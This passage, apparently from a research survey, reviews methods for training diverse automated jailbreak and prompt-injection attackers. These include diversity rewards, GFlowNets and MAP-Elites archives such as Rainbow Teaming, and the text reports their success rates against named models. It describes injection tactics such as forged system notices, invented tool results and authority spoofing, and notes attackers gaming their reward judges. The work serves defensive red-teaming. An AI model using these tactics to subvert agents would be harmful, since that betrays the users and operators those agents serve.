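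*CoFiBreak* is best compared with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, because it uses SEMA's effectiveness reward and adds the diversity terms. Against Llama-3.1-8B, both attackers broke 98.1% of HarmBench requests within ten attempts, but CoFiBreak's diversity score was 0.363, compared with 0.197 for SEMA. The researchers also labeled successful attacks on three newer models using a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies. For the same number of successes, the CoFiBreak attacker used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

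This is better evidence than embedding distance alone, and the separate list reduces the risk that the attacker only learned to satisfy the training judge. But a conversation may contain strategies that contributed nothing to its success, including perfunctory turns added to earn the strategy credit. Removing one strategy at a time from successful conversations would show which ones mattered.

The ablations used 30 HarmBench requests with five attacks on each.

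| Version | Success (share of attacks) | Requests broken within five attacks | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No strategy credit | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No local or global credit | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Request left in the embeddings | 70.7% | 100.0% | 0.220 |
| Effectiveness threshold set to 0 | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

The embedding credits had the largest effect on embedding diversity, as expected. The strategy credit had less effect, but the table doesn't count strategies, so it doesn't test that credit's intended effect. Removing the strategy credit also lowered success by 9.4 points. With 150 attacks in each condition, the standard error of that difference is at least 5.6 points, so it could be due to chance. Removing the threshold lowered success by 25.4 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

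The attacker's success also depends on the weight of the diversity credits. With all three at about a third of their usual weight, the attacker broke every request within five attempts. At about twice the usual weight, it broke 73.3%.

### How attackers exploit diversity rewards

The easiest way to make attacks look different is to pad them. If an attacker adds 30 unrelated words to each of two identical 30-word injections, using different words for each, the injections still share 28 three-word sequences but now contain 88 distinct ones between them. The three-word distance rises from 0 to 1 − 28/88 = 0.68, even though the tactic is the same.

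Beutel and colleagues saw their attacker add arbitrary text in this way and introduced the length term to stop it. The term never falls below 0.5, so that other goals take priority over brevity. Padding could therefore still raise the reward if it more than doubled the diversity term.

An attacker can also be novel by producing nonsense, which is unlike everything else. If the example at the start of this section included a third tactic that never works, the attacker with b = 1 would use it for one attack in six, and overall success would fall from 25.5% to 21.3%. Whether the program rewards nonsense depends on how it combines success and novelty, as these invented scores show.

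| Attack | Success | Novelty | Sum | Product | Sum, with novelty paid only if success is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| Strong and new | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Weak and new | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the success and novelty scores can reward nonsense as highly as a strong attack. Multiplying them gives nonsense no reward, but can rank a weak new attack above a strong familiar one. Gating, which rewards novelty only above a threshold of success, avoids both problems.

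Gating the novelty reward on success does little to prevent rewording, because a reworded attack still works. Beutel and colleagues found that the curiosity-driven attacker's jailbreaks scored as fairly diverse but looked much the same to a human reader. Tactic labels reduce the reward for rewording, although an attacker can exploit the judge that assigns them. An attacker can also exploit the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and so pass the gate without beating the defender.

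Some failures need their own checks. For example, the attacker in AdvGRPO sometimes answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt to elicit the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues look for signs of this, such as code blocks and numbered lists, and set the prompt-quality reward to zero when they find them.

Gating can also disable the diversity reward when successes are rare, which is common in injection training. *CoFiBreak*'s diversity credits compare the qualifying attacks in a group, so at least two must qualify. If 1% of injections work, only about 0.3% of groups of eight contain at least two successes, so the diversity reward would almost never affect training. Developers could first train the attacker until it succeeds more often, though it may have narrowed by then. They could also give partial credit for progress, such as getting the agent to mention the injected instruction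 without obeying it.

### Changing where the attacker starts

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, gave their jailbreak attacker varied examples before co-training and no diversity reward during it. The harmful examples came from SorryBench, a benchmark with 440 harmful requests, each rewritten with 20 strategies such as role-play and persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro added reasoning that leads from each request to its rewritten version, and the attacker learned to imitate both the reasoning and the rewritten request. The examples also included 20,000 harmless requests.

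Wen and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, the attacker combined strategies in ways they had not seen before, such as role-play with translation. They give examples but no count of the trained attacker's tactics. They judge the attacker by its success against defenders from different stages of training, not by how varied its attacks are.

A defender trained against an attacker that had skipped the varied examples was safer on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, which succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the full method. But it answered only 87.6% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, compared with 96.8% for the full method. At least on this benchmark, the varied examples made the defender more helpful but not more robust.

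Varied examples can delay a better tactic from taking over, but they don't prevent it. In the two-tactic example, the odds in favor of forged notices grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. If invented tool results start at 50% of attacks instead of 1%, their odds start 99 times as high, which delays their disappearance by ln 99 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11 rounds. This delay could be enough if training is short or the defender soon learns to resist forged notices.

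A penalty for moving away from the starting model could preserve the variety for longer. GRPO often includes one, based on the KL divergence between the attacker π and a fixed reference model:

KL(π ‖ reference) = −H(π) + H(π, reference)

H(π) is the attacker's entropy. The last term, the cross-entropy, is high when the attacker writes text that the reference would rarely write. Minimizing the divergence therefore encourages variety but also pulls the attacker toward the reference. Yin and colleagues dropped this penalty from PISmith because an ordinary language model contains little information about effective injections, and replaced it with the entropy bonus described earlier.

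Whether the penalty favors variety depends on the reference. Suppose the reference uses one tactic 99% of the time and another 1% of the time. An attacker that uses both equally has a divergence of 1.61, while one that uses only the common tactic has a divergence of 0.01, so the penalty favors collapse. If the reference uses both tactics equally, those divergences become 0 and 0.69, so the penalty favors variety. A model that has already learned from varied examples would therefore make a much better reference than an ordinary one. MAGIC's training objective includes this penalty, but its main ablations don't test how much the penalty contributes.

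## Can an attacker be trained to sample many strong attacks instead of the best one?

A diversity reward changes what the attacker is rewarded for, while another approach keeps the reward for success and changes the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the attacker to maximize its average reward. A generative flow network (GFlowNet), which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward.

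Suppose an attacker can write only three injections, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1. If trained to maximize reward, it would write the first one every time. If trained as a GFlowNet, it would write each in proportion to its reward, or 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Raising the rewards to a power greater than 1 before training makes the attacker favor high-reward injections more strongly, while a power between 0 and 1 makes it choose more evenly.

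| Power | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Average original reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 6.0 |

In the earlier two-tactic example, an attacker that sampled the tactics in proportion to their success would settle at 60% forged notices and 40% invented tool results.

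The contrast with ordinary reinforcement learning is less sharp when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. As *Active Attacks* sets out, the best possible attacker under a penalty of strength β also spreads its output:

p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

A GFlowNet can learn from stored attacks that earlier versions of the attacker wrote, whereas methods such as PPO rely on fresh attacks from the current attacker. A rare success can therefore contribute to many GFlowNet updates.

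### Trajectory balance

The usual training objective for language models is trajectory balance. For an attack x, the loss is

L(x) = [log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²

R(x) is the reward for attack x, and p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes x, which is the product of its token probabilities. Z, the normalizing constant, stands for the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. The loss is 0 for every attack only when p(x) = R(x)/Z.

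In the example with three injections, Z is 10. If the attacker writes the first injection 80% of the time, the term in brackets is log(10 × 0.8 / 6) = +0.29, so the update makes that injection less common even though it is the best one. If the attacker writes the second injection 10% of the time, the term is log(10 × 0.1 / 3) = −1.10, so the update makes it more common.

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the program learns an estimate of that sum, Z, along with the attacker. If the estimate is 5 instead of 10, every attack looks half as common as it should be, even when the attacker samples each one in the right proportion. The update then makes the attacks in the batch more likely. If the current attacker generated those attacks, these errors cancel out over many batches, but in a small batch they can push the attacker toward a few texts.

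Noisy rewards make this worse. The target may answer the same attack differently each time, and the judge makes mistakes. Because the loss uses the logarithm of the reward, scoring a weak attack at 0.02 instead of 0.01 causes as large an error as scoring a strong one at 0.8 instead of 0.4. Raising rewards to the tenth power makes both errors ten times as large.

### The first use against language models

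The idea came to automated attacks on language models through Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*. Theirs is a jailbreak study in the broad sense, since the attacker looks for requests that draw harmful answers. It chooses the requests itself, so much of the variety is in their subjects. The reward is

R(x) = h(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

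where h(x) is the judge's probability that the answer is harmful, combined over several answers by a geometric mean. The second factor favors natural text. A small β makes the attacker more selective about harm, and a small γ makes it more selective about naturalness.

The two factors are hard to balance. In one pair of the researchers' examples, the judge's scores were nearly equal, but the logarithms of the naturalness factor were −83 and −26. An attacker that sampled exactly in proportion to R would write the more natural request over 10²⁴ times as often as the other.

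Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They saved every request from GFlowNet training that passed thresholds for harm and naturalness, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate them. The table shows the share of 1,024 requests that got harmful answers. Every attacker was trained against Gemma-2b except one, which was only given five examples in its prompt.

| Attacker | Gemma-2b | Llama-2-7b | Llama-3-8b | Mistral-7b |
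|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 25.5% |
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet alone | 11.6% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 66.6% |

The attacker trained with REINFORCE wrote almost identical requests, which failed completely on nine of the ten other models tested. But the GFlowNet alone did worse against Gemma than a model that had only seen five examples. The imitation stage made it effective, and that stage weights all saved requests equally, so the resulting attacker no longer samples in proportion to reward.

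The GFlowNet helped by finding requests worth imitating. Against Llama-2-7b, it found 9,021 that passed the thresholds, while PPO with a novelty reward found none. The two methods differ in both their objective and their use of stored attacks, so this comparison cannot show which difference helped.

A small replication suggests that the two-stage method still works on newer models. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3-1.7b attacker against Gemma3-4b. The two stages raised the attacker's success rate from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between attacks from 0.62 to 0.54. The paper does not report results for each stage separately or compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning.

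### Removing the normalizing constant

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, also a jailbreak study, removed Z by comparing attacks in pairs. For attacks a and b, their contrastive loss is

L(a, b) = [log(p(a)/p(b)) − log(R(a)/R(b))]²

If attack a has twice the reward of attack b, the attacker should write a twice as often. The total reward of all attacks, Z, doesn't affect this ratio because it appears in both p(a) and p(b) and cancels. Kwon and colleagues prove that, if all rewards are positive and the attacker can produce every text, the average loss reaches 0 only when the attacker samples in proportion to reward.

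They also changed the program to ignore pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.65, since noise could explain the difference. They replaced the naturalness factor with a fluency rule, which rejects an attack if its seven least likely tokens are too improbable on average.

The main results cover 1,024 attacks per method on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A cluster is a group of successful attacks with similar embeddings.

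| Attacker | Success rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| GFlowNet with trajectory balance | 93.8% | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Stable-GFlowNet's attacks are clearly more varied than the older GFlowNet's, at about the same success rate. The comparison with Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that Kwon and colleagues used without retraining, is less clear. Jailbreak-R1 had only about 75 successes, and practically every one formed its own cluster. Stable-GFlowNet had about 948 successes, or seven per cluster. In samples of 75 successes from each, Jailbreak-R1 would probably have more clusters.

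The ablations suggest that the contrastive loss deserves only part of the credit.

| Version | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, original naturalness factor | 14 |
| Trajectory balance, new fluency rule | 67 |
| Contrastive loss, new fluency rule | 108 |
| Contrastive loss, new fluency rule, small differences ignored | 121 |

The fluency rule made the largest difference. Without it or another check on naturalness, neither loss produced any successful attacks, because the attacker learned to write gibberish that the judge scored as somewhat harmful. The pairwise comparison was not essential. Replacing log Z with a batch average gave 106 clusters, and a batch median gave 110. Ignoring small reward differences added 13 clusters, about the standard deviation between runs of the full system.

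Kwon and colleagues did not count tactics, and the 134 clusters do not represent 134 tactics. The attacks covered seven categories of harm, most often violent crime, compared with four for the older GFlowNet.

### Retraining the target between rounds

A GFlowNet can still miss attacks that are hard to find. In *Active Attacks*, an ordinary GFlowNet was one of the attackers whose samples stayed within a single category. It wrote only about finding people's locations or home addresses, but the embedding distances between its samples were fairly high, so they didn't reveal how narrow the attacks were.

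*Active Attacks* addresses this by training the target after each round to refuse the successful attacks found so far. It then resets the attacker to its original weights and clears its replay buffer, but keeps the successful attacks in a separate collection. At the end, it trains a new attacker to imitate the attacks from all rounds.

If the target in the three-injection example learned to resist the first injection, so that that injection's reward fell from 6 to 0.06, the ideal shares would become 1.5%, 74% and 25%. The attacker in each round may still be narrow, but the collection becomes more varied over successive rounds.

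With this procedure, the attacks covered six of 11 categories of harm. Diversity rose over five rounds and then leveled off. The extra training took only about 6% more time. To compare coverage, the researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks and another to refuse those from *Active Attacks*, then attacked each copy with the other method. The *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the ordinary GFlowNet's.

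The paper's claimed improvement of more than 400-fold is the ratio of these two numbers, which means little when one is so close to zero. The 31.28% also has a standard deviation of 25.5 points over three runs. But the same comparison on three other targets gave 24% to 31% in one direction and less than 1% in the other, so the gain in coverage is probably real.

The benefit does not depend on proportional sampling, since adding the same rounds to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty reward improved both attackers. The main comparisons don't separate the effect of retraining the target from that of resetting the attacker. Resetting might explain part of the difference from Tava's co-trained attacker, which kept its weights and still collapsed.

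### Many phrasings can make one tactic dominate

A GFlowNet balances texts, not tactics. The share of a tactic is

share = (number of texts that use it × their average reward) / Z

Suppose forged system notices have 900 possible phrasings with a reward of 0.3 each, and invented tool results have 100 with a reward of 0.6 each. The total rewards are 270 and 60, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would forge notices 82% of the time, even though each invented tool result earns twice the reward.

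Raising the rewards to a power can reverse the imbalance without removing it. Forged notices still make up 69% of attacks at a power of 2, but invented tool results make up 99% at a power of 10. The shares are equal only near a power of 3.2, and that number would change with every new pair of tactics.

Developers could instead choose a tactic first and train the attacker to sample texts that use that tactic with probability proportional to their reward. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming does something close to this by assigning a style before its GFlowNet attacker writes each attack.

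The naturalness factor creates another imbalance, which could especially affect authority spoofing. A fake role marker or log entry may work well but be improbable under an ordinary language model. Multiplying its reward by that probability would make the attacker avoid it, and a rule against very unlikely tokens might reject it entirely.

### What would have to change for prompt injection

No published study appears to use proportional sampling for prompt injection, or in co-training where both models keep learning. For injection, Yin et al. use GRPO instead, and He et al. use a diversity reward. Lee et al. and Kwon et al. keep the target fixed while the attacker trains. *Active Attacks* comes closest to co-training, but it restarts the attacker after each change to the target.

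Injection rewards are often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The logarithm of 0 is undefined, so failed attacks need a small positive reward, and its size strongly affects how often the attacker succeeds. Suppose each failure gets 0.001 and failing texts outnumber working ones by a million to one. A perfect GFlowNet would succeed in only about 0.1% of attempts. Squaring the rewards would raise this to 50%, and cubing them to 99.9%. Successful texts would remain equally likely at every power, since each has a reward of 1.

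The total reward also differs between scenarios. One web page may offer many ways to divert an agent and another very few, so a single learned Z cannot be right for both. Comparing attacks only within a scenario would avoid this problem, and GRPO's groups already supply several attempts at each scenario. In co-training, it would also remove the need to keep updating an estimate of Z as the defender changes.

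Stored attacks would still have outdated rewards after each defender update. When Lee and colleagues changed the target, they rescored the saved requests against the new one and repeated only the imitation stage. The retrained attacker was more successful than the unchanged one and didn't need another round of GFlowNet training. A developer could do the same for each new defender, but the attacker would find new tactics only if the search also continued.

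## How does a quality-diversity archive of attacks work?

A quality-diversity archive stores a varied set of attacks outside the attacker, so it can preserve a tactic after the attacker stops using it. The archive has a cell for each kind of attack, and a new attack can replace only a weaker one in the same cell. In the earlier two-tactic example, a forged system notice could replace a weaker forged notice but never an invented tool result.

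Most attack archives use an algorithm called MAP-Elites. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, present it as a way to map the good solutions to a problem instead of finding only the best one. It could look for the fastest robot of every height and weight, for example. Applied to attacks, it works as follows:

1. Choose the behavior descriptors and divide each into categories. Every combination of categories is a cell.
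2. Seed the archive by testing a few starting attacks and putting each in its cell.
3. Pick a stored attack at random.
4. Alter it, or combine it with another stored attack.
5. Test the new attack and work out which cell it belongs to.
6. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it beats the cell's occupant, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it. Return to step 3.

### Four proposals on a two-by-two grid

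Suppose an archive for the bakery scenario has two descriptors, the injection's claimed sender (the mail program or the user) and its position in the message (the start or the end). The program seeds the archive with one attack that works 40% of the time, a forged notice from the mail program at the start of the message. It then makes four proposals.

| Proposal | Altered from | Cell | Success rate | Decision |
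|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seed | User, start | 10% | Keep: the cell is empty |
| 2 | Seed | Mail program, start | 35% | Reject: the seed works 40% of the time |
| 3 | Proposal 1 | User, end | 25% | Keep: the cell is empty |
| 4 | Proposal 3 | User, start | 30% | Keep: it replaces proposal 1 |

The program kept an attack that worked 10% of the time but rejected one that worked 35% of the time, because the second attack's cell already held a better one. The archive ended with attacks in three cells, with success rates of 40%, 30% and 25%, for a coverage of 75% and a QD-score of 0.95.

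Proposal 1 was weak, but proposals 3 and 4 both descend from it. A search for the single best attack would probably have discarded proposal 1. Mouret and Clune argue that searching all the cells at once helps each of them, because the easiest way to reach a good solution in one cell may be to alter a solution from another.

The fourth cell is still empty. Mouret and Clune write that a cell can be empty because no solution of that kind exists or because the search has failed to find one. Here, the program hasn't tried a mail-program notice at the end of the message. If the archive also required a minimum success rate, an empty cell could mean that the defender resists that kind of attack.

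A mediocre attack can also win a cell by luck. Suppose the program tests 20 versions of a forged notice ten times each, and every version has a true success rate of 30%. There is a 62% chance that at least one version will succeed in six or more tests. The archive would then record a success rate of at least 60% and might reject a later notice whose true success rate is 50%. Retesting the stored version before deciding whether to replace it would reduce this error.

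### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of search to attacks on language models, with jailbreaks as the focus of its main experiments. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten harm categories and ten attack styles. The style closest to authority spoofing is authority manipulation.

The program picks a stored prompt at random to rewrite and chooses a cell for the new version, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. Llama 2 70B then rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the cell's category of harm and then to fit its style. If the result shares too much wording with the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The judge votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and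 the program keeps the prompt that drew the less safe answer in the cell.

Comparing answers avoids a problem with fixed scoring scales. On such a scale, once a stored prompt has the highest possible score, no new prompt can beat it, even if it elicits a more dangerous answer.

Because the program chooses the cell in advance, it doesn't need a classifier to label each prompt, but nothing checks that the prompt fits the cell. The rewriting model could put a role-play prompt in the cell for authority manipulation. A full grid can also contain many near-copies. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter, the share of stored prompts that succeeded rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused effective prompts across cells. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to harmful requests made to tool-using agents, also warns that coverage is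 not a definitive measure of diversity, so it measures the variety of actions, wording and meaning separately.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Against Llama 2, the full method beat one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that altered prompts only within their own cells. The second comparison supports the idea that moving attacks between cells helps the search.

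### Fine-tuning on the archives

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether training on the archived prompts could make a model safer. They built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B, containing 1,500 prompts in total. They had a larger Llama model write safe refusals to the prompts in 12 archives, trained the 7B model on these, and tested it on the other three.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
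| Held-out prompts that worked, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
| Held-out prompts that worked, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR, another automated jailbreak method | 14% | 0% |
| New archive from a second round of attack | 92% | 39% |
| Mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |

Only one or two of the 300 held-out prompts still worked after training. But those prompts came from the same search against the same original model, so they probably resembled the training prompts closely. In the second round, the search could adapt to the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive worked. The fine-tuned model was much safer, but testing it only on the old archives would have overstated its safety.

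The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of variety, because it has no comparison with a model trained on 1,200 attacks from a narrow attacker. The drop in PAIR's success suggests that the training helped against a different method, though PAIR was not very successful to begin with. The training set contained only attacks and refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. A reward model's helpfulness score fell only from 0.518 to 0.513, but such a score could miss this problem.

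Samvelyan and colleagues expect that more rounds of alternating attack and fine-tuning would make the model even more robust, but they did not test this.

### RainbowPlus keeps more than one attack per cell

An archive that holds only one attack per cell discards a good attack as soon as it finds a slightly better one for that cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every sufficiently different jailbreak that scores above 0.6, where the score is a judge model's estimate of the probability that the answer is unsafe.

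Scoring each attack separately makes the archive practical. Scoring 20 new attacks takes 20 judgments, while comparing each one with 100 stored attacks would take 2,000.

Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while Rainbow Teaming kept 100. Dang and colleagues report that the two methods' prompts were similarly diverse, but they calculated RainbowPlus's diversity from only the best prompt in each cell, because self-BLEU takes too long to compute for the whole collection. The result doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts add any variety. The measure also counts only the single words that prompts share, so it would reveal little about tactics anyway.

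The best prompts from each RainbowPlus cell succeeded 95.55% of the time on one set of starting prompts, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. Part of that gap may come from picking the best of many attacks. RainbowPlus still did better with the median-scoring prompt from each cell, but even that prompt had passed the 0.6 threshold, whereas a Rainbow Teaming prompt only has to beat the previous prompt in its cell. The two methods also judge attacks differently, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to larger cells.

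Keeping several attacks per cell would show the defender different wordings of the same tactic, which could make it harder to memorize one text. If the defender learned to resist the strongest attack in the cell but not the others, one of the others could replace it.

### Evolving strategies instead of prompt text

A search that alters an attack's text can spend much of its time on paraphrases. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026), the search instead alters a short description of a jailbreak, which names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a text encoding and a persona. A template turns the description into a prompt, so changing the main strategy always changes the tactic, at least as the search defines it.

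The archive crosses six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges, for 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them, or 16.7%, and found few new cells after about 20 generations. Some of the empty cells may be unreachable, because a fixed template tends to give attacks with the same strategy and encoding similar lengths.

Claims of authority appeared in 9% of the filled cells, compared with 31% for hypothetical framing. Mitra suggests that impersonation gives the search less to exploit. But the authority strategy used a fixed kind of system-override message, so the result may reflect the weakness of that template. The result is even weaker evidence about injection, where spoofing is more useful.

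The judge scored responses crudely, by looking for common refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 responses found about 12% of its labels wrong. It gave every attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same score of 0.4, meaning "ambiguous," so the search could fill empty cells but could not replace an attack with a better one. The same problem could arise in co-training once a defender resists nearly every attack. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a jailbreak study with the same strategies and encodings, gives partial credit for answers that are relevant but harmless or harmful but off-topic, which gives the search more score differences to select on.

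### Incremental speciation: groups without a fixed grid

A grid requires someone to choose its categories before the search begins. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, instead let prompts form groups, called species, based on similarity. The program picks related prompts as parents for new ones and creates a new species when it finds a set of similar prompts that don't fit any existing species. The search was for prompts that elicit harmful content, so the attacks are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injections.

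They tested two measures of distance. One uses embeddings. The other uses a model that estimates whether one text implies another:

distance(p, q) = 1 − ½ × [P(p implies q) + P(q implies p)]

They combined each measure with two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' best member. The density rule, incremental DBSCAN, links neighboring prompts into chains. If prompts A and B are 0.08 apart, B and C are 0.08 apart, and A and C are 0.15 apart, a density threshold of 0.10 can put all three in one species. With the same threshold and A as the leader, the leader rule would leave out C.

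Chains can join prompts that have little in common. In a test on 3,139 stored prompts, the density rule with the implication measure put 96% of the grouped prompts into one species, and 80.6% of all grouped prompts were off-topic for their species. With embeddings instead, the largest species held 14% of the grouped prompts, and 1.7% were off-topic.

Shelar and Desell then ran each version ten times, with 2,000 prompts per run. Fitness is a moderation tool's score, from 0 to 1, for illicit content in the target's answers, with a deduction for refusals.

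| Version | Median number of species | Median fitness of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader rule | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings, density rule | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, leader rule | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, density rule | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | Not applicable | 0.60 |

The density rule scored higher with both measures, but the 95% intervals for the differences included zero (−0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings, −0.004 to 0.315 with implication). The number of species was a poor predictor of performance, since a version with 55 species and one with two tied for first. The best 50 prompts became less varied over time in every version, and neither grouping rule consistently slowed the decline.

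The clearest gain was a wider spread of topics. With embeddings and the density rule, the 21 species whose best prompts scored at least 0.9 covered 20 topics. For prompt injection, though, topic diversity is the wrong kind to preserve, because attacks on different topics can use the same tactic.

Speciation doesn't need a list of categories, so it has no empty cells to show which tactics are missing. If no prompt in the search imitates the agent's own reasoning, for example, no species will form for that tactic and nothing will mark the gap. Shelar and Desell compared their versions with a search without species but not with a fixed grid, so their experiment can't show whether speciation or a grid finds a wider range of attacks.

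### Using an archive in co-training

In co-training, an archive could supply attacks for the defender and starting examples for the attacker while the search keeps adding new attacks. *DéjàQ* (2026) shows that an archive can work inside a training loop by evolving a MAP-Elites collection of problems alongside the model that trains on them. Researchers have tested parts of this loop for attacks, mostly with jailbreaks. Mitra leaves the joint evolution of attackers and defenders to future work.

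The program can draw a cell at random and then draw an attack from that cell, which keeps a common tactic from dominating the defender's training. Suppose four cells contain 900 forged notices, 50 invented tool results, 30 false user confirmations and 20 imitations of the agent's reasoning. Forged notices would make up 90% of the training attacks if the program drew evenly from all 1,000, but only 25% if it drew a cell first, with the other three tactics also at 25% each.

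The fine-tuning data from Rainbow Teaming was balanced in this way, because each of the 12 archives contributed one prompt per cell. But Samvelyan and colleagues did not compare it with an unbalanced set. Sampling cells evenly in injection co-training is still a proposal. Its drawback is that the defender would spend as much time on cells it has mastered as on those where it is weak. The program could reduce the share of mastered cells without dropping them, as with the minimum probabilities discussed for saved attackers.

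The program also needs to re-score stored attacks after the defender changes. Suppose a forged notice worked 90% of the time when it entered the archive but works only 5% of the time after a defender update. If the archive keeps the old score, it will reject a new notice that works 30% of the time. Re-scoring would let the new notice replace the old one in its cell, and would also correct scores inflated by luck. An archive that compares answers instead of storing scores needs the current defender's answer to both attacks, since the old answer came from an earlier defender.

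An archive's success rate can depend heavily on its target. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts from archives built against Mistral 7B succeeded 96% of the time on that model but only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat 7B, counting a prompt as successful if any of four answers was unsafe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* also replays archived jailbreaks on other models, and it keeps the judge from the original search so that changes in success can't come from a change of judge. These tests support re-scoring an archive when the target changes, but they don't show whether re-scoring it between defender updates improves co-training.

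Re-scoring 100 attacks with 20 episodes each would take 2,000 episodes after every update. An archive the size of RainbowPlus's would take more than 200,000. The program could instead re-score a few attacks from each cell and test the rest only if those have stopped working. It should also keep some attacks that no longer work, in case the defender forgets how to resist them.

Archived attacks can also give a new attacker a varied start, either through imitation training or through examples in its prompt. Researchers have tested both approaches with stored attacks, but not with balanced samples from a quality-diversity archive:

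- Wen and colleagues trained their jailbreak attacker on a stored pool of rewritten requests before co-training.
- *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a co-training study of tool-using agents that includes injection defenses as baselines, first trained its attacker on about 10,000 adversarial tasks from six categories and about 10,000 harmless ones.
- The injection attacker in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* sees four examples in each prompt, drawn at random from its 16 hand-written patterns.

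Drawing those four examples from different cells would guarantee that the attacker is shown four kinds of attack. A developer could also reset a collapsed attacker and retrain it on equal numbers of attacks from every cell. This would bring back tactics it had stopped using, though reinforcement learning could narrow its range of tactics again.

RETA, the injection defense that He and colleagues trained with a dictionary of attack patterns, first teaches its attacker to apply varied known strategies to new injected tasks. It then adds a description of an injection's strategy to an archive only if the injection works and the current dictionary explains it poorly. Every 50 steps, it rebuilds the dictionary from the archive. This resembles an archive in co-training, except that the target stays frozen while the attacker learns, and the defender trains afterward on the collected injections.

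### Do hand-designed mutations limit variety?

In the ARLAS paper, Wang and colleagues object that evolutionary methods such as Rainbow Teaming still depend on people to design the mutations and the starting attacks. The search may never find a tactic that the designers overlook. They present ARLAS's trained attacker as a way around this.

The objection applies to some methods more than others. Rainbow Teaming uses hand-written examples to show the rewriting model each attack style, but that model can still produce unexpected text. Mitra's search can only combine the strategies and encodings on its lists. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) attacks models that grade the steps of a solution, and its search can only use five kinds of edit at five sizes. One kind states a wrong conclusion in authoritative mathematical language.

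ARLAS also depends on human choices. Its attacker first imitated attacks generated by larger models, and Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts for those models. Reinforcement learning can then move the attacker beyond those examples, but it can only reinforce tactics that the attacker happens to try.

A fixed grid exposes gaps. If the cell for false user confirmations is empty or holds only weak attacks, a developer can direct more of the search there, as Rainbow Teaming does automatically. The embedding distances that ARLAS reports would not reveal such a gap.

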